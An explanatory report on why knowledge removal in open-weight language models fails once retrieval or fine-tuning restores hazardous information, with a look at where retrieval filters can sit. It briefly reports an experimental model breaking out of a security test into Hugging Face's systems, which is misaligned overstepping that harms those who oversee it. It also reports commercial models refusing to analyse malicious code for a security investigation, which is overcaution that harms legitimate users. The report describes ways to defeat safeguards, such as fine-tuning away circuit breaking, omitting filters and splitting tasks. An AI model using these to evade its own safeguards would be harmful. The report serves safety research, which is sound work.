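# Why retrieval filters cannot protect open-weight models whose hazardous knowledge has been removed

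## What is an open-weight model with knowledge removed, and what does retrieval add to it?

A large language model is a program that produces text, and most of its knowledge comes from the text its developer trained it on. That text usually includes material on dangerous subjects, such as research on making pathogens more transmissible or techniques for breaking into computer systems. Developers can try to leave this material out, or to remove the knowledge afterwards with further training. Both efforts matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot supervise them. Search tools complicate both efforts because they let a model use text it retrieves after training.

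### Weights, context and retrieval

A model gets its information from its weights and its context. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as parameters representing the strength of connections between nodes in a neural network, which training repeatedly adjusts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release advanced models, describes them more simply as capturing what the model has learned. Knowledge of one subject is stored in numbers that also serve other subjects, which is part of why it is hard to remove.

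The context is the text a model receives when someone uses it. It includes the user's question, the conversation so far and any documents supplied with them. Reading the context does not change the model's weights.

Suppose a developer trains a model on text that never mentions a rare disease. A user asks which enzyme the disease affects, and the model can only guess, perhaps from the disease's name. The user then pastes in a review article about the disease and asks again. The model can now name the enzyme and probably explain the effects of the defect, because the article supplies the missing fact and the model's weights already hold a good deal of general medicine. If the user starts a new conversation without the article, the model can again only guess.

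In practice the user seldom has to find the article by hand. Retrieval means finding documents outside the model, on the web or in a local collection, and placing them in its context. The search tool that does this is ordinary software running alongside the model, and whoever runs the model decides whether to attach one. They can also attach a retrieval filter, a safeguard that blocks search queries, sources or returned documents before they reach the model. (Data filtering, despite the similar name, happens much earlier and concerns the training text.)

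The same applies to more harmful subjects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through online retrieval.

### Hosted and open-weight release

In a hosted deployment, users reach the model only through servers that someone else runs, usually the developer. The host can inspect and filter all inputs and outputs. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights and users run the model themselves. Some companies offer something in between, letting customers retrain a model that stays on the company's servers. An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open source, since most developers who publish a leading model's weights don't release its training data or training software.

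Bengio and colleagues list several good reasons for developers and researchers to want open weights. People with few resources can study and build on models they could never afford to train, adapt them to neglected languages, and keep sensitive data on their own devices. Outside researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. Advanced open-weight models are also only several months behind the best proprietary ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

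In exchange, the developer first gives up the ability to see how the model is used. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a case of misuse to its source. The admission carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models itself.

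The developer also cannot take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. A model-hosting platform such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which will stop many casual users but does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A corrected version likewise helps only where users choose to install it.

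Finally, the developer no longer controls the software around the model. Companies that host models commonly add programs that screen questions and answers for signs of harmful use, and a retrieval filter is a program of this kind. A developer can publish such programs with the weights. Casper and colleagues think this is worthwhile, but they call the programs trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

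The developer of an open-weight model has to put its safeguards into the weights, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Users can undo that with a modest amount of further training. Knowledge removal looks more promising because it does not depend on the model refusing anything. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper on data-filtering experiments by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, gives the intuition that if a model does not know how to make a bomb, it is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses a request.

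### Two ways to remove knowledge

Data filtering means leaving documents on a hazardous subject out of the training data so the model never learns from them. This is hard because developers have to sort hundreds of millions of documents using little computation. EleutherAI first searched for about 6,000 terms that rarely occur outside the targeted area of biology. In the more careful version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed each document that contained two or more of these terms. The whole process added less than 1% to the computation required for training. Without the review, the filter removed roughly a tenth of the training data, much of it harmless, but the resulting models did about as well on most general tests as models trained on unfiltered data.

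Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU changes the model's activations, the internal signals that pass between layers as the model processes text. Training minimises L = L_forget + α · L_retain. The forget term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and makes them abnormally large, so that later layers can do little with them. The retain term penalises any drift from the original activations on ordinary text, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Unlearning takes far less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that further training can rapidly undo it, while filtering offers greater resistance.

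### Measuring what is gone

Nearly all the evidence on knowledge removal in this field comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. The academics and consultants who wrote them instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The writers withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is decent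 evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge in biology, though it comes from a single small model.

As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a high WMDP score does not mean that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The test also does not measure the difficulty of getting equipment and materials, which some critics regard as the real bottleneck. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge needed to assist with misuse. But WMDP is a closed-book test. The model sees only the question and the options, so the score reflects only the knowledge in its weights. Only an open-book test, which supplies a passage containing the answer, can show whether the same model would be useful with the right paper in its context.

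Even in the weights, removal is usually partial. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published an experiment on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on an equal number of documents that had passed the filter. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing alone earns 25%, so the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which the company reported as a 33% relative reduction. About two thirds of the measurable knowledge therefore remained. The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code.

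Those numbers come from a medium-sized model that already knew little about the subject, and from one setting of the filter, which the researchers could make stricter with some loss of ordinary science. The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a filter. One classifier was the best at recognising harmful documents in a trial on documents written by other models, but it made results slightly worse when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data.

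Other efforts removed more knowledge. EleutherAI brought models with 6.9 billion parameters close to chance on the biology questions. RMU lowered the score of Yi-34B, a larger model, from 75.3% to 30.7% in biology, a reduction of almost nine tenths by Anthropic's measure. Yi-34B lost only about two points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. But its score on MMLU's harmless virology questions fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, so unlearning had removed ordinary virology along with the hazardous kind.

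Unlearning does not necessarily remove more knowledge than filtering does. RMU changes only three layers of the network, and Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure knowledge more than erase it, a difference that is hard to detect from a test score. It is also uncertain how well filtering will work in much larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the targeted subject more sharply as models grew, but the largest of those models had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Casper and colleagues worry that larger models may instead learn more from the few documents a filter misses, and so need more thorough filtering.

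### The attacker

How much protection any of this gives depends on who is trying to get around it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the general case for specifying the adversary before a release, because tests of a model's capabilities aren't informative enough unless they are tied to a particular adversary's strategies, aims and constraints.

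This report considers an attacker who has the weights of a model from which the developer has removed hazardous knowledge. The attacker runs the model on machines they control and attaches a search tool they choose, which searches the web or documents they have collected. They may also retrain the model. No company sees their questions or the documents the tool retrieves.

Much of the research was designed for a weaker opponent than this one. Li and colleagues mainly considered hosted models, where the provider can apply unlearning just before deployment and users never have access to the weights. They state that their work does not deal with people who teach an open model the missing knowledge again.

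Tse and colleagues observe that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical expertise, so for now the risk is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. Smaller models require less of both. An attacker who only uses search doesn't have to change the weights, but needs documents that contain the answers and a model that can use them. Retraining requires enough suitable text, and how much is enough depends heavily on how the developer removed the knowledge.

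Judging whether a release is safe also requires a baseline, which is usually what people can already do with existing models and other tools. The risk a release adds to that baseline is called its marginal risk. An attacker with a search engine could read the same papers without any model. Whether to publish the weights therefore depends on how much harder knowledge removal makes misuse for an attacker who can leave out the retrieval filter.

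## Can a model use knowledge that was removed from its weights?

A model can usually use removed knowledge if someone puts that knowledge into its context. Removal takes facts out of the weights but leaves the model able to read, so it can still answer questions about a biology paper it is given. The main exceptions are models that break down whenever the hazardous subject comes up, usually because their developers trained them to. So far, people who hold the weights have been able to reverse that training.

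### Why perfect removal would not be enough

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to a change in what developers want from unlearning. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy. If a patient withdraws their records from a training set, the model should then behave as though it had never trained on them. Methods that guarantee this result are called exact unlearning. Developers later adopted unlearning to control dangerous content, where the goal is to make a model unable to perform some task, such as helping to develop a bioweapon. A model can fully meet the privacy goal and still perform the task, because language models can learn new facts and tasks from their context, an ability called in-context learning.

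Shumailov and colleagues call basic facts axioms and call whatever a model can derive from them theorems. In their toy example, the axioms are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger from a model to stop it from reasoning about tigers. The model still has the concepts "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras, and it still has "cat". A user can describe an animal as a big, striped cat and ask about it. The model can answer without ever having encountered the word "tiger". The developer could also remove "striped", but then the model could no longer recognise a zebra.

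Real subjects overlap in a similar way. A model that can help with school chemistry essays has much of the chemistry that explosives involve. When Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove hazardous biology from their model, it also lost ordinary virology.

Shumailov and colleagues also put the claim in symbols. Let M be the original model and X̂ the knowledge that the developer forbids. An unlearning method u produces a new model, M̂ = u(M, X̂). An adversary can then find a prompt for which

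M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

When the right text is in its context, the unlearned model answers questions on the forbidden subject much as the original model did without that text. The paper calls this ununlearning, and the term also covers knowledge the model never learned.

The argument also applies to data filtering. At best, unlearning can produce a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forbidden material. Such a model can still reason about tigers once a user describes one. Neither better unlearning nor better data filtering can therefore solve the problem, unless the developer is willing to remove the neighbouring knowledge too.

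Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers still need content filtering, which checks the queries a model receives and the responses it gives. These checks have to run for as long as people use the model, because a user can reintroduce the knowledge at any time. The researchers are not very hopeful about such filters. Whether a query is dangerous can depend on its context, and an attacker can split a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless. The text that restores the missing knowledge may also look innocent, like the description of a big, striped cat.

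Developers could instead train the model to treat a subject as off limits. But then they have to foresee the harmful uses, and a malicious user may infer from a refusal to give one particular recipe that the recipe is worth having. Shumailov and colleagues apply their warning to openly released models too, although a developer who releases a model openly gives up the external filter.

The condition sets no limit on what the prompt contains. If the prompt must contain a complete set of instructions, the attacker already has what they need and the model adds little. If one line of description is enough, removal has achieved almost nothing. *UnUnlearning* contains no experiments showing where real subjects fall between these extremes, and it says that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description.

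Tigers are also an easy case because a short definition captures what matters about them. Much hazardous biology is experimental, and nobody can derive from general principles what a particular laboratory found when it altered a virus. To learn that result, the attacker needs a document that reports it, and a search tool is a convenient way to get one.

### The open-book experiment

The most direct test comes from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* work on data filtering. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models had the same design and amount of training as a baseline trained on unfiltered text, so any large difference between them should come from the filtering.

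EleutherAI needed questions that a model could answer either from memory or from a passage. It took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for unlearning, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write multiple-choice questions from them. Each question had to meet three conditions:

- It had a single correct answer that an expert would know without seeing the abstract.
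- A non-expert would find it hard without the abstract.
- A non-expert who had the abstract would find it trivial.

Each model took the test both closed-book and open-book, with the abstract as the supplied passage.

EleutherAI reports that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract. With the abstract, it scored far better, only slightly below the baseline model. EleutherAI published the scores as a chart without exact figures, so the size of the gap is uncertain. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may draw on both the weights and the context, which would give the baseline model a small advantage from what it already knew.

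The closed-book result also helps validate the questions. Multiple-choice tests often contain accidental clues. For instance, EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. For the new questions, it told Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest one. The filtered model's near-chance score suggests that these questions contained few such clues that it could use, so its improvement in the open-book version very likely came from reading the abstract.

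The scores don't show how much comprehension the questions required. EleutherAI describes the questions as trivial for anyone with the abstract, but its instructions to Claude asked for challenging PhD-level questions that take deep understanding and solid background knowledge even in an open-book exam. If Claude wrote such questions, the filtered models must have relied on a fair amount of their own general biology knowledge, and the result is worrying. If the questions were trivial, a model could pass by finding the relevant sentence and matching it to an option.

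In both cases the test measures what a model does after a perfect search. The abstract always contains the answer, with nothing misleading or contradictory beside it. An attacker's search tool would return a mixture of useful, irrelevant and mistaken documents, and someone would have to decide which to trust and how to combine them.

Even a modest amount of irrelevant text makes it harder for a model to find an answer in what it reads. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave eleven models 445 harmless questions, each with five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs that included the answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.8% correctly and Llama-3-8B 65.2%. Those models date from 2024 and current ones probably do better, but the task was far simpler than combining findings from several research papers.

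EleutherAI's models were weaker than these. According to the model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, they had no training in following instructions and often fall into repetition. That model scored about 53% on the full WMDP biology set, against 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger open-weight model. If a model this limited can take an answer from an abstract, a stronger one almost certainly can, so the basic finding should hold for larger models. The experiment is much weaker evidence of what a model without the knowledge could do with a whole library. Whether open-book success carries over to real tasks is a separate question.

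### Building the safeguard into the weights

A developer who cannot rely on a filter around the model might try to change the weights so that the model fails when hazardous text appears in its context. Refusal training is the obvious way to do this, but it transfers poorly to questions accompanied by documents. An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to the same eleven models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

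Dangerous documents explain only a small part of this. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of questions even when An and colleagues had classed the paragraphs as safe. One model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Models also added material from their own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. Knowledge removal would presumably reduce that last problem, since the model would have less to add, but it would not stop a model from using a harmless document for harmful purposes.

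EleutherAI tried circuit breaking, a training technique that other researchers had introduced in 2024. It scrambles a model's internal activity when the model processes a targeted subject. This should leave the model unable to produce a useful answer, so the technique doesn't depend on the model detecting and refusing harmful requests.

The training uses one collection of harmless text and one of hazardous text. EleutherAI attached small sets of extra trainable weights, called low-rank adapters, at six layers of the network and trained them towards two goals. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were. On hazardous text, they should become orthogonal to the originals. If h is the list of numbers that a layer originally produced for a piece of hazardous text, and h′ is the list it produces after training, the aim is

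h · h′ = 0

Later layers learned to use information that lay along h, so they should have little information to use once the activations no longer point in that direction at all. RMU instead pushes the activations for all hazardous text towards one fixed direction.

EleutherAI also tested a version with latent adversarial training, which searches for changes to the model's activations that would bring the unwanted answers back, then trains the model to withstand them. Each training step used four steps of this search. The two versions performed about equally well overall, but the adversarial one tended to better resist some prompts designed to draw out the suppressed knowledge.

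In principle, circuit breaking should work on retrieved text as well as on remembered facts, because it scrambles the model's internal representations based on what the text is about. An abstract on a dangerous pathogen is about the same subject as a question on it. Data filtering only keeps the model from learning certain facts, so it doesn't stop the model from using them when somebody supplies them.

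The open-book test supported this. EleutherAI applied circuit breaking, with and without the adversarial step, to models it had already filtered. These models tended not to answer biology questions correctly even when they were given an abstract that contained the answer.

Circuit breaking also did well on closed-book questions. The EleutherAI model card gives scores on 868 WMDP biology questions, excluding those that other models could guess from the options alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.0%. A leading filtered model scored 34.0%, and the unfiltered model with the adversarial version of circuit breaking scored 27.4%, close to chance.

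The adversarial version of circuit breaking hardly changed the unfiltered model's average on four tests of general ability. Plain circuit breaking lowered the most strictly filtered model's average from 55.5% to 52.6%. These tests do not measure how well the model would summarise a paper on a dangerous virus for a vaccine researcher. The summary would presumably be useless, since the training applies regardless of who is asking or why.

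### The combined attack

All these results come from models whose weights were still as the developer left them. EleutherAI then combined fine-tuning (further training on chosen text) with access to the abstract. None of its models withstood the combination, including the filtered models with circuit breaking.

Fine-tuning quickly removes circuit breaking. It is much slower at restoring the facts that data filtering kept out, but an attacker with the abstract doesn't need the model to know them. Fine-tuning only has to restore the model's ability to read about the subject, and retrieval supplies the facts. An attacker can exploit the known weaknesses of both methods in turn, even though engineers often layer safeguards so that one will hold if another fails.

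The fine-tuning may not require hazardous text. In a separate closed-book test, EleutherAI fine-tuned its models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not rise. An attacker could plausibly disable circuit breaking with harmless text and then use the search tool, though the test did not include the open-book questions.

Reading is harder to remove than facts, probably because a model learns to read from nearly everything it trains on. EleutherAI suspects that data filtering works for precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small subset of documents, which a developer can leave out. But no developer can filter out the ability to understand a paragraph about viruses while keeping the ability to understand one about bacteria, because it is largely the same ability. Circuit breaking can block that ability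 on one subject, but most of what the model needs for reading remains in the weights, and a little further training seems to be enough to restore the blocked ability.

### When unlearning damages reading

Some unlearning methods unintentionally impair a model's ability to use information in its context. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on two fairly small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B. They trained the models on profiles of fictitious authors, which could not have been in their original training data, and then applied unlearning to 5% of the profiles. They asked the models about the removed authors with and without the answer in the context, and another language model graded the replies from 0 to 1.

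Every unlearning method made Gemma noticeably worse at using an answer supplied in its context. The smallest drop was 15.5%, and three methods, including RMU, reduced performance almost to zero. In one example, the context stated that an author called Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi. After unlearning with NPO, the model replied that she grew up in Tokyo. After RMU, it produced a string of meaningless syllables. In another example, neither rephrasing the context nor providing clues from which the model could infer the answer helped the RMU model.

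*UnUnlearning* argues that if ununlearning is a problem for perfect unlearning, imperfect unlearning can only make it worse. These experiments go against that part of its argument, because imperfect unlearning made it harder for models to use the context. A model never trained on the profiles should not have this difficulty. Methods like RMU and NPO penalise the model's normal processing of the forgotten text, which also impairs its processing of the same text in the context. Peng and colleagues found the least damage with UNDIAL, which trains the model towards alternative answers instead of penalising the old ones, but UNDIAL was also less effective at removing the knowledge.

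Peng and colleagues regard the damage as a defect. They have in mind material such as copyrighted books and personal records, which a developer may have to remove from the weights but which a user can legitimately supply and ask about. Their remedy is an extra term in the training objective. Most unlearning methods, like RMU, combine a forget term with a retain term. If L_f and L_r are the model's errors on the two kinds of text and the λs set the balance, the new objective is

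J = −λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + λ_c · KL(p_w ‖ p_orig)

The last term measures how far the model's answers differ from those of the original model when both have the question and the relevant passage. Minimising it keeps the model's open-book behaviour close to what it was before unlearning. The closed-book part of the training is otherwise unchanged.

The table gives the graders' scores for three methods, with and without the extra term.

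| Model | Method | Closed-book, standard | Closed-book, with extra term | Open-book, standard | Open-book, with extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

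With RMU and the extra term, the models could recall almost nothing about the removed authors, yet they answered nearly every question when given the passage. A model can therefore lose nearly all its recall of a subject and still answer questions from a text about it, as Shumailov and colleagues supposed. But scores fell when Peng and colleagues put the answer in longer, noisier text or beside contradictory statements, which is another reason to treat clean open-book tests as a best case for the attacker.

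Leaving the defect in an open-weight model on purpose, as a crude defence against retrieval, seems unlikely to stop the attacker considered here. The remedy as published needs a copy of the original model, which an outsider may not have, but further training can rapidly undo unlearning in any case, as Glarou and Jaggi observe. An attacker who gets gibberish in reply to a question about a paper will also have a good idea of what to fix. Developers have a commercial reason to fix the defect themselves, because people expect a model to use the documents they give it.

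The experiments are limited evidence about hazardous subjects because fictitious biographies are narrow and self-contained, while virology connects with much of the rest of biology. A model trained to break down on virology would probably have trouble with a wider range of harmless documents than one trained to break down on a few invented authors.

### Later work on the problem

Casper and colleagues list resistance to retrieved information among the open problems for open-weight models. They note that circuit breaking worked in models as released but failed after tampering, and they say tamper-resistant safeguards against this kind of attack remain unaddressed. Most other recent work on safeguards in the weights has had other goals.

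*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in one part of the weights, which the developer then removes. Its experiments used models of up to 254 million parameters, with Spanish and the biology in Wikipedia as stand-ins for dangerous subjects. The researchers expect the method to be about as vulnerable as data filtering when an adversary supplies the missing information in context. They recommend it as one safeguard among several.

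*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies how to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen capability through fine-tuning on new data. An attacker can avoid this defense by using retrieval, which adds documents to the model's context without changing its weights.

DETER, a method from Glarou and Jaggi, combines data filtering with an extra training step. At regular intervals while the model trains from scratch, this step makes it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, which in their experiments is medicine. They measure the model's resistance by how much fine-tuning an attacker needs, and their medical exams supply only the question, so we can't tell from the results how well the model would use a medical paper in its context.

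There is some reason to think a model trained with DETER would use a retrieved passage badly. In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, DETER raised the error on correct medical answers roughly three times as much as filtering alone did, but raised the error on biology questions only slightly more than filtering did. The model also became worse at predicting unseen medical text, which suggests that the training affected how it processes such text as well as which facts it holds. If so, DETER might make a model worse at reading about medicine in a way that is harder to undo than circuit breaking. But a clear passage containing the answer might equally be enough to overcome the effect, as it was for EleutherAI's filtered models. An open-book test before and after fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities.

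## Why does a retrieval filter depend on who hosts the model?

Models trained to fail on hazardous documents have lost that behavior when retrained, so the remaining option is a retrieval filter that keeps the documents away from the model. The filter works only if whoever runs the software around the model leaves it in place.

### One search, step by step

OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models are a good example because OpenAI filtered their training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and later trained them to use a browsing tool (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the data filtering ineffective. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

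Suppose a user asks gpt-oss about a drug that regulators approved after June 2024, when the model's training data ends. The model can't search the web itself, because it only produces text. It writes a short request to the browsing tool, such as a search for the drug's name. The software around the model detects the request, sends it to a search service, adds the results to the model's context and runs the model again. The model may then write a request to open one of the pages or find a phrase on it, which the software handles in the same way. The search ends when the model writes an answer for the user instead of another request.

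You.com, which provides the tool's default search service, gives sample code for this in its guide *OpenAI GPT OSS*. The user installs the tool as a separate package, enters a key from a You.com account and runs the model with any software they like. A few lines of the user's own code pass the model's requests to the tool and return the results. OpenAI calls the software it supplies for the tools "basic reference harnesses", and developers are free to replace it. The *GPT-OSS* guide for SGLang, a program for running language models, says users can start a demonstration tool server or connect the model to an outside one. SGLang's web search uses Exa, a different search company.

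There are four points in this loop where someone could put a filter.

| Step | Possible filter | Who runs it in a hosted deployment | Who runs it on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes a search request | Query filter, which blocks requests on hazardous subjects | The host | The user, though the search service may also screen queries |
| The software carries out the request | Source list, which permits or blocks particular websites | The host, sometimes using the customer's settings | The user, though the search service decides which pages it covers |
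| Documents come back and the software places them in the context | Document filter, which checks the text before the model reads it | The host | The user, though the search service may withhold pages |
| The model answers | Answer filter, which checks what the model has written | The host | The user |

An answer filter acts after the model has read the documents, so it isn't a retrieval filter, but it can catch some of what retrieval filters miss.

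A query filter has little information for telling dangerous searches from harmless ones. A student and an attacker may search for the same virus in the same words, and an innocent query may return a page containing a dangerous detail.

Source lists are easy to enforce but crude. According to OpenAI's guide to the web search it runs for its hosted models, customers can set a list of up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked websites for their own applications. Blocking 100 sites would leave nearly all of the web open. A list of permitted sites is much stricter, but the guide's example list includes PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. EleutherAI's filtered models could answer most of its open-book questions with only an abstract from a biology paper. Customers can also restrict OpenAI's tool to pages already in its store. In principle, a host could screen a fixed store of pages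 in advance, which it can't do with the live web.

A developer that has built a classifier to filter training data could probably reuse it to filter retrieved documents, since both tasks involve judging the text itself. Filtering quickly enough is harder, because OpenAI's longest searches can draw on hundreds of sources while the user waits. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company handles a similar problem when screening material on biology. Small, fast classifiers pick out the material on that subject, and a slower reasoning model reviews only what they select. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation.

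A host can also combine these filters with what it knows about the customer. If an attacker splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, as Shumailov and colleagues feared, the host at least sees all the parts when they come from one account.

### The same weights on someone else's servers

Groq, a company that sells access to models running on its own servers, offers both gpt-oss models with search built in. According to Groq's *Browser Search* guide, the customer adds one setting to a request, and Groq's servers run the search using Exa. Groq could put a filter at any of the four points, and its customers could not remove it.

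A customer might instead find papers elsewhere and paste them into a question. A filter on Groq's search results would miss these papers, but they would still pass through Groq's servers, where Groq could check them before they reach the model. Hosting the model therefore gives a company more control than supplying the search tool does, but a host that wants to keep hazardous papers from the model has to screen everything that enters the context.

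Even excellent filters at Groq would restrict only Groq's customers. Anyone who dislikes them can download the same weights or look for a less strict host. OpenAI can't intervene either because, according to its help page for gpt-oss, it doesn't serve these models through its own products or receive the data sent to copies that people run themselves.

Many people use open-weight models through a host. In September 2026, the journalist Peter Hall reported in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Mozilla had found that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter is a marketplace for AI models. Hosts could therefore filter much ordinary use, though a careful attacker would avoid them.

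### Filters and licence terms that come with the weights

A developer could publish a filter alongside the weights, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight text classifiers that OpenAI released in October 2025. The user supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model classifies the text under that policy and explains its reasoning. Someone deploying gpt-oss could write a policy on hazardous biology and use gpt-oss-safeguard to check every document that a search returns. OpenAI leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the classifications.

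An attacker running an open-weight model will leave out the retrieval filter, because its classifier is a separate program and the main model works just as well without it. Undoing circuit breaking takes at least a little retraining, whereas leaving out a filter takes no work and saves the computation the filter would have needed.

A developer cannot reliably make an open-weight model depend on a retrieval filter, because the user controls both the weights and the software around them. If the developer trained the model to ignore documents that lack a mark of approval, the user could add the mark to every document, since the user runs the software that adds it. The developer could instead issue marks from its own server, using a signature that nobody else can forge, but the program that verifies the signature would still run on the user's machine. Users could also train away the model's tendency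 to require the mark, as they can with other safeguards in the weights.

Some developers have tried to protect safeguards through the licence. The October 2025 version of NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement automatically ends a user's rights if they disable or bypass a safety guardrail in the model without replacing it with a "substantially similar" one. The agreement defines the model broadly enough to include software that NVIDIA shares with it, so the clause might cover a retrieval filter published with the weights. It is less clear whether the clause covers someone who builds their own search tool and never installs the filter.

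The wording of the clause matters little to a determined attacker. The weights run just as well after the licence has ended, and someone willing to risk prosecution for making a biological weapon has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a software licence. To bring that lawsuit, NVIDIA would first have to find out what the person was doing on a private machine and who they were.

NVIDIA has since published another agreement without the clause. The licence in NVIDIA (2026) is irrevocable, except that it ends for users who bring certain patent or copyright lawsuits. OpenAI releases gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, with a usage policy. It asks people who think the models' output violates its policies to fill in a report form, but when an attacker works alone, nobody else sees the output to report it.

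Filters and licence terms do more for ordinary users. A hospital or school that sets up an open-weight model wants to keep harmful material out, will probably read the licence, and is unlikely to have the staff to build its own classifier. OpenAI warns such organisations that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products. A filter that is on by default will also stop some people who are merely curious and won't bother to remove it.

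Some researchers think much of AI safety now has to happen in this surrounding software. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software that turns a chatbot into an agent that can act by itself. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, one of Casper's co-authors, said that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. This is a good reason to examine how companies deploy open-weight models as well as the models themselves. But it helps less against an attacker who builds the whole system and can leave out safeguards.

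Strict filters can also drive away legitimate users. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A virologist whose search tool keeps removing papers on the virus they study would have a similar reason to switch the filter off.

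### Search services and data holders

Search services are the outside companies most likely to see part of what happens on a private machine. The gpt-oss browsing tool needs a key from a You.com account, so You.com could refuse a suspicious query, withhold pages from its results, or close the account.

But You.com is in a much weaker position than a host. It receives search queries and page requests, while the user's original question and the model's answer can stay on the private machine. The tool also saves the pages it fetches during a session, as *OpenAI GPT OSS* explains, so the model can return to another part of a page without a new request. And the user can switch to Exa or another service, or fetch known pages directly from their publishers' sites. To stop a determined attacker, nearly every search service would have to apply similar filters, including those that people use without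 an AI model, and this would also affect scientists looking for the same papers.

Publishers and databases have stronger control because they hold the documents. If they restrict access to one, the restriction applies whichever model or search tool the reader uses. Most recent proposals for such restrictions concern scientific data that could be used to train specialised biology models.

The most detailed is by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, who sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

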